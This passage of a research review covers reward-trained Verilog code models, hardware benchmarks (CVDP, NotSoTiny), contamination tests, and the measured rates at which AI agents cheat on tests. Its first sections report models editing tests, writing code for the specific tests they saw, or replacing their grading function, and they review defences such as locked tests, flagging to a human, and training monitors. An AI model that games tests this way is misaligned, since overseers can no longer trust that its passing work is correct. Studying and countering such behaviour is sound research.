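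Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so rates vary widely even within one company. Reinforcement learning is standard at the leading developers, so differences this large suggest it doesn't have to produce an agent that cheats often. The scores don't show which part of a model's training caused the differences.

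Gemini 3.8 Flash is also one of the two models in the hardware audit, but the audit's result is hard to compare with Gray Swan's because Gray Swan counts behaviour the agent should have avoided, while MAGE and ACE-RTL were supposed to satisfy the testbench.

### Protecting the tests and checking them

Restricting access to the tests is the simplest remedy. When Thaman tightened the environment, with stricter checks on each step and less access to files, the average rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success barely changed, at 82.8% compared with 83.2%. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing but also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read but not edit the tests preserved performance and stopped one form of cheating, though models could still write code for the particular tests they saw.

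*CLOSER-Bench* (2026) applies this to hardware agents. The agent gets a public set of checks but can't change the testbenches, reference models or tool scripts. A hidden evaluator then rebuilds the design with clean scripts and tests it under conditions the public checks didn't include.

A model also needs an acceptable way to report a bad test. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. In Verilog training, a plain pass-or-fail reward gives full marks to a model that builds the wrong circuit to pass a bad test and nothing to one that reports the problem. The reward could instead give some credit for correctly pointing out a contradiction.

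Developers can also look for cheating during training. A monitor, such as a second language model, flags suspicious answers, which developers then either penalise or leave out of the update. Penalising flagged answers prevented cheating more reliably than omitting them did for the 4B Qwen model that could replace its grading function. This makes sense in GRPO, where a penalised answer gets a lower advantage and the model learns to avoid it, while the model learns nothing from an omitted answer. But a monitor that wrongly flags legitimate programs makes the model worse at coding.

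Finding a faulty check takes fewer resources before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes attacking the checker with unusual answers to see which it wrongly accepts. For Verilog, a developer could submit an empty module, a circuit with constant outputs and designs with known bugs.

Developers can't tell from the rewards alone which passes are false. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record of training doesn't help detect wrong answers that the checker accepted. Developers need outside information, such as an audit of some of the answers. In the paper's simple simulated tasks, corrections based on audits reduced hacking and increased the share of correct answers.

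Formal equivalence checking would miss the contradictory problems in VerilogEval and ChipBench, because their reference designs depart from the prompts. Finding these errors requires checking the reference design against the specification, either by having an engineer compare the two or by using a contract that an engineer has reviewed.

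## CVDP and NotSoTiny: performance on larger and newer designs

Most teams that trained Verilog models on test results measured their gains on VerilogEval and RTLLM. A better score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar designs, even where the problems are sound. The designs are short, averaging about 17 lines in VerilogEval and 38 in RTLLM according to *NotSoTiny*, and their testbenches check only some inputs. The problems are also public, so a model may have been trained on the answers before it was trained on test results.

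Comparing a model's scores before and after reinforcement learning doesn't remove the problem of memorization. If the model partly memorized an answer during its original training, reinforcement learning can make it produce that answer more reliably. Its pass@1 will then rise, even though the same training might not help it with circuits it has never seen.

### Looking for memorised answers

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *VeriContaminated*, tested twelve language models for contamination, meaning that benchmark material had leaked into their training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so the team used two indirect methods:

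- CDD compares many answers from one model to the same problem, 50 in this case, and counts how many tokens differ between them. If the answers cluster unusually tightly, it flags the problem.
- Min-K% Prob looks at the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, here the bottom 20%. Unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens that the model finds very unlikely. If even the least likely ones have a fairly high probability, the method flags the problem.

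The table shows the share of problems that each method flagged, and the share that the model solved.

| Model | RTLLM: CDD | RTLLM: Min-K% | RTLLM: solved | VerilogEval: CDD | VerilogEval: Min-K% | VerilogEval: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 98% | 44% | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 32% | 99% | 97% | 37% |
| Llama 2 | 24% | 84% | 0% | 18% | 68% | 4% |
| CodeQwen 1.5 | 78% | 10% | 26% | 26% | 4% | 18% |
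| DeepSeek-Coder | 58% | 8% | 42% | 27% | 10% | 20% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the two GPT models' strong results to contamination, but a flag doesn't prove that a model reproduced a memorized answer. Most engineers would write the four-line counter in much the same way, so a model that is good at Verilog will also write it that way each time, with high probability on every token. Both methods would then flag a problem the model had solved without memorization. CDD would be especially misleading for models trained with reinforcement learning, because that training tends to make a model's answers more alike.

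The numbers are another reason for doubt. Min-K% Prob flagged 84% of RTLLM for Llama 2, even though the model solved none of its problems. The methods also produce very different rates for CodeQwen and DeepSeek-Coder, and the rates depend on the thresholds the team chose.

One of the team's case studies has the same ambiguity. After fine-tuning on Verilog, Llama 3.1 wrote a shift register with the same expression as the reference solution, `{shift_reg[2:0], in}`, while the original model shifted the bits the wrong way. The team treats the match as memorisation, but this is the usual way to write a shift register, and the model may have learned that convention from fine-tuning.

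A model can also fail to reproduce answers it was trained on. In *CHIPCRAFTBRAIN*, Eryilmaz (2026) fine-tuned a 7B Qwen2.5-Coder model on 5,715 examples, including successful solutions to VerilogEval problems. The model still solved only 36.5% of VerilogEval with one attempt per problem.

Comparing training sets directly with benchmarks is more informative. Wang and colleagues found that designs in the RTLCoder dataset closely resemble reference solutions in both VerilogEval and RTLLM. VeriReason's training problems came from RTLCoder, so any near-copies that survived its filters may have contributed to its VerilogEval scores. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) calls for private test sets that keep changing, so that models can't memorise them.

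### CVDP: 783 problems written by engineers

Pinckney, Deng and colleagues (2025) took the more expensive approach of commissioning new problems for their benchmark, *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (CVDP). About 35 hardware engineers, each with more than four years of experience, wrote 1,313 problems, of which 783 remained after expert review and automatic filtering.

CVDP's problems fall into 13 categories. Besides writing a design from a specification, a model may have to complete or modify existing code, fix a bug, combine modules, write parts of a testbench or answer questions about a design. In 617 problems, the model gets everything in a single prompt. In the other 166, an agent gets a small project with files and tools.

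Most code problems in CVDP use a test harness, usually a Python program that runs the design in simulation. CVDP confirmed that each reference solution passed its harness and that the unfinished code failed. Models may write and run their own testbenches, but the rules bar them from seeing the harness or the reference solution. CVDP scores answers to questions about code by their overlap with a reference text or by another language model's judgment.

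CVDP was much harder than the older benchmarks. Llama 3.1 405B passed 57% of the specification-based problems in VerilogEval v2 but only 31% of those in CVDP. The best model in the original tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 34% of the code problems overall. It fixed 53% of the buggy designs but wrote a working output checker for a testbench only 6% of the time.

Scores have risen since. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, March 2026) reported 58.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 50.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, with one answer per problem and no tools. These figures appear to cover the 302 single-prompt code problems that don't involve writing testbenches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on those categories average about 43%, which is the fairer baseline for measuring the gain.

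CVDP is still a simulation benchmark, so it can accept wrong designs. It is also public, and models released since June 2025 may have trained on it. *Summary and key improvements in CVDP 1.1.0* (2026), from the industry group Si2, describes a June 2026 expansion that added 100 larger problems with bugs placed by hand. Their code comes from more than 40 open-source projects, so models may have trained on the original, working versions. In July, Si2 also launched a public leaderboard for chip design models, announced in *Introducing the LBC-bench Leaderboard* (Berke, 2026).

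### Specialised models on CVDP

In *ACE-RTL*, Deng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five existing Verilog models and their own new 32B model, which generates the code in the ACE-RTL system, on four CVDP categories. The table gives pass@1 without test feedback, with the number of problems in each category in brackets.

| Model | Completion (94) | From a specification (78) | Modification (55) | Debugging (35) |
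|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTLCoder 7B | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| CodeV 7B | 3.8 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OriGen 7B | 18.3 | 19.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 |
| CraftRTL 15B | 8.1 | 12.3 | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| ScaleRTL 32B | 25.3 | 29.0 | 25.8 | 30.9 |
| ACE-RTL's generator 32B | 39.6 | 49.7 | 65.1 | 56.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 37.9 | 49.5 | 42.9 | 51.4 |

CraftRTL scored 68.0% on VerilogEval v2, 5 points behind Claude 4 Sonnet's 73.0%, but it was 37 points behind on CVDP's specification tasks. A developer choosing between the two by their VerilogEval scores could not have predicted the larger gap.

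Debugging was the weakest category for OriGen and CraftRTL. Both had trained on repairs, but OriGen's examples came from compiler errors, and CraftRTL used its planted bugs mainly to improve the writing of new designs. ACE-RTL's generator trained on 1.7 million examples, which included editing and debugging tasks as well as specifications, and it did far better at editing and debugging. Deng and colleagues attribute the older models' poor results to training on shorter and simpler code. Model size probably matters too, but it can't fully explain the scores near zero, because Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar size, scored 17.2% on CVDP before Shi and colleagues trained it.

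These failures are not evidence against testbench rewards, because the five older models were trained with SFT alone, without such rewards. CodeV predates CodeV-R1 and lacks its reinforcement learning. ACE-RTL's generator, the best Verilog model in the table, was also trained with SFT alone. The comparison included neither CodeV-R1 nor VeriReason.

### NotSoTiny: rebuilding a missing module

*NotSoTiny* takes its problems from Tiny Tapeout, a programme in which people submit small designs for manufacture on a shared chip. The benchmark removes one module from each project, and the model has to write a replacement. The model gets no written specification, so it has to infer what the module should do from the surrounding code. The missing modules average 118 lines, about seven times the VerilogEval average.

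NotSoTiny started with 1,572 projects, which yielded 5,309 tasks. Many people resubmit a design with small changes, so the benchmark kept only the oldest version of each, which left 3,062 tasks. Its equivalence checker then compared each original design with itself. Only 1,114 tasks passed, so the final benchmark favours designs that the checker can handle.

Scoring uses the same kind of formal check as VeriThoughts. The tool looks for inputs that make the original and new versions produce different outputs. For circuits with memory, the check covers 30 clock cycles, so according to the paper it can miss bugs that take longer to appear. It may also reject a reasonable module, since the surrounding code doesn't always determine how the missing part should handle inputs it rarely receives.

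The best of eleven open models, Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion parameters, wrote code that compiled in 86.8% of cases but matched the original in only 23.4%. DeepSeek-R1 matched 20.7%. Of the two specialised Verilog models, HaVen-CodeQwen matched 4.2% and OriGen 3.3%. OriGen has a context window of only 4,096 tokens, which may be too small for many of these projects. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't show what the strongest current models can do. The scores also can't be used to judge testbench training, because VeriReason, VeriPrefer and CodeV-R1 were not among the eleven.

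Tiny Tapeout collects new designs two to five times a year. The developers plan to add them to the benchmark as they appear and drop old ones, which should keep part of it newer than any model's training data. So far, scores show no clear link to the age of the designs. Qwen3-Coder matched 18.0% of modules from the oldest round, 19.2% from the newest, and between 20.0% and 28.6% in the rounds between them. If it had been recalling older designs, it should have scored lower on newer rounds, although the rounds may also differ in difficulty.

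### Systems that receive test results while they work

Some systems score far higher on CVDP than any single model. In the full ACE-RTL system, a simulator runs each design against the benchmark's own test harness. Claude 4 Sonnet compares the expected and actual outputs and suggests a fix, and the generator tries again. Five of these processes run in parallel for up to 30 rounds each, allowing up to 150 attempts per problem. ChipCraftBrain, Eryilmaz's system, uses Claude models without any Verilog training and allows up to five rounds. HORIZON, the system in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*, continued until it passed every problem.

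| System | Most rounds used or allowed | Completion | From a specification | Modification | Debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-RTL's generator, one answer | No feedback | 39.6 | 49.7 | 65.1 | 56.0 |
| ACE-RTL's generator, any of five answers | No feedback | 40.4 | 52.6 | 67.3 | 57.1 |
| ACE-RTL | 30, in five processes | 80.9 | 96.2 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| ChipCraftBrain | 5 | 93.6 | 96.2 | 96.4 | 88.6 |
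| HORIZON | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The generator has the same weights in the first three rows, so training can't explain the 26- to 46-point rise from one answer to the full system. Extra tries alone seem to help little, since five independent answers added only 1 to 3 points. Most of the improvement must come from the test results, Claude's advice and the many further attempts. When Deng and colleagues replaced their generator with Claude 4, the system still did well, but not quite as well.

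ChipCraftBrain's overall score of 94.7% covers only 302 of the 783 problems. The other 481 include the agent projects, the questions about code and the testbench tasks that need a commercial simulator. Eryilmaz reports a 61-point gap over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 33.56%, but that baseline includes the difficult testbench categories that ChipCraftBrain skipped. A closer baseline is Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models inside ChipCraftBrain, which scored 50.7% with a single answer per problem. The gap over that baseline is 44 points.

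Part of the remaining gap may come from tuning to the benchmark. ChipCraftBrain uses rules that add technical advice to a prompt when it detects certain kinds of problem. Eryilmaz developed these rules while diagnosing failures on VerilogEval, CVDP and ChipBench, and some of them cover types of circuit that the Claude models had repeatedly got wrong. On ChipBench, the system solved 15 of 45 problems.

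Results from the scoring harness also give a system information that a designer wouldn't have. In one ACE-RTL example, a decoder kept failing its final test. By comparing expected and actual outputs, the system worked out that the decoder needed an alignment step that the specification did not clearly state. The design passed once the generator added it. An engineer with only the specification might have omitted that step, and the harness can't show whether the specification's author wanted it.

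Ordinary design tools help less when the harness stays hidden. In tests by Shi and colleagues, access to a simulator and other tools raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 46.6% to 51.5% on CVDP and GPT-5.2 from 41.5% to 51.5%. On CVDP's agent problems, Yubeaton and colleagues found that tools raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 36.7% to 43.5% and GPT Codex-5.3 from 42.0% to 45.7%, but lowered the other three models' scores. One of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, fell from 47.4% to 42.4%, and more detailed instructions only brought it back to 47.6%. The agents in this second study also had to find and edit the files through a command line, which caused failures unrelated to circuit design.

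### CodeV-R1 before and after its testbench reward

Measuring what testbench training adds on new designs requires comparing two versions of one model that differ only in that training. One such comparison exists for CodeV-R1. Wizwand's *Verilog generation on CVDP cid03* (2026), a web page that collects published scores, lists both versions' scores on CVDP's specification tasks. The figures appear to come from the ChipMATE paper by Yu and colleagues.

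| CodeV-R1 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 26.2% | 42.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 26.8% | 43.3% |

The same training added more than 10 points on RTLLM but less than one here. This fits the CodeV-R1 paper's suggestion that the model improved most on problems resembling its training set. The training could still have produced a useful gain, because with only 78 problems, a score near 27% has a standard error of about 5 points, and comparing two versions on the same problems removes only part of that uncertainty.

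RTL-Interact gives a more favourable result. Reinforcement learning added 5.4 points on CVDP for the 8B model and 6.2 for the 32B model, and the 8B model needed 64% fewer tool calls. But both versions could use design tools during the test, so the gain may reflect better use of feedback rather than better first designs. The 8B model barely improved without the extra rewards for how it checked its work.

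Other comparisons, in *QiMeng-SALV* and by Teng and colleagues, isolate some effects of using test results in training, but they report scores only on VerilogEval and RTLLM. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) applies GRPO with a testbench reward to general models that had no hardware code in their later training. This makes the effect of GRPO easier to isolate, but the paper also measures the change on VerilogEval. Collini and colleagues used formal checks on VeriReason, but compared it with a model that had neither its SFT nor its GRPO, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

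### The comparison that is still missing

A better experiment would train two copies of one SFT model on the same problems with the same computing budget, one with a testbench reward and the other with more SFT. Extra training then couldn't explain a difference between them. Several runs of each would show how much the results vary by chance.

Both copies of the model would then rebuild modules from a Tiny Tapeout round that closed after all their training data was collected. A formal equivalence check would determine the score, and a longer simulation would look for bugs that appear after the check's 30-cycle limit. Neither test should share code with the testbenches used in training, because a flaw in the shared code would hide errors the model had learned from the reward. An engineer could also review a sample of rejected modules for reasonable alternatives to the original design.

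The first test should run the models without tools, to measure how training changed the designs they produce on their own. A second test could give both copies the same simulator and the same number of attempts, and hide the scoring check from them. Sampling settings need equal care. Knechtel and colleagues cite a study in which the settings alone changed one model's pass rate by up to 25.5 points, and the best settings for VerilogEval did not predict the best ones for RTLLM.

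Success rates are also more precise when measured on more tasks. At a success rate of 20%, the standard error is about 1.2 points with 1,114 tasks but 4 points with 100. A single new round may have only a few hundred. A team could begin without training anything, by running the two existing versions of CodeV-R1 on each new round and pooling the results.
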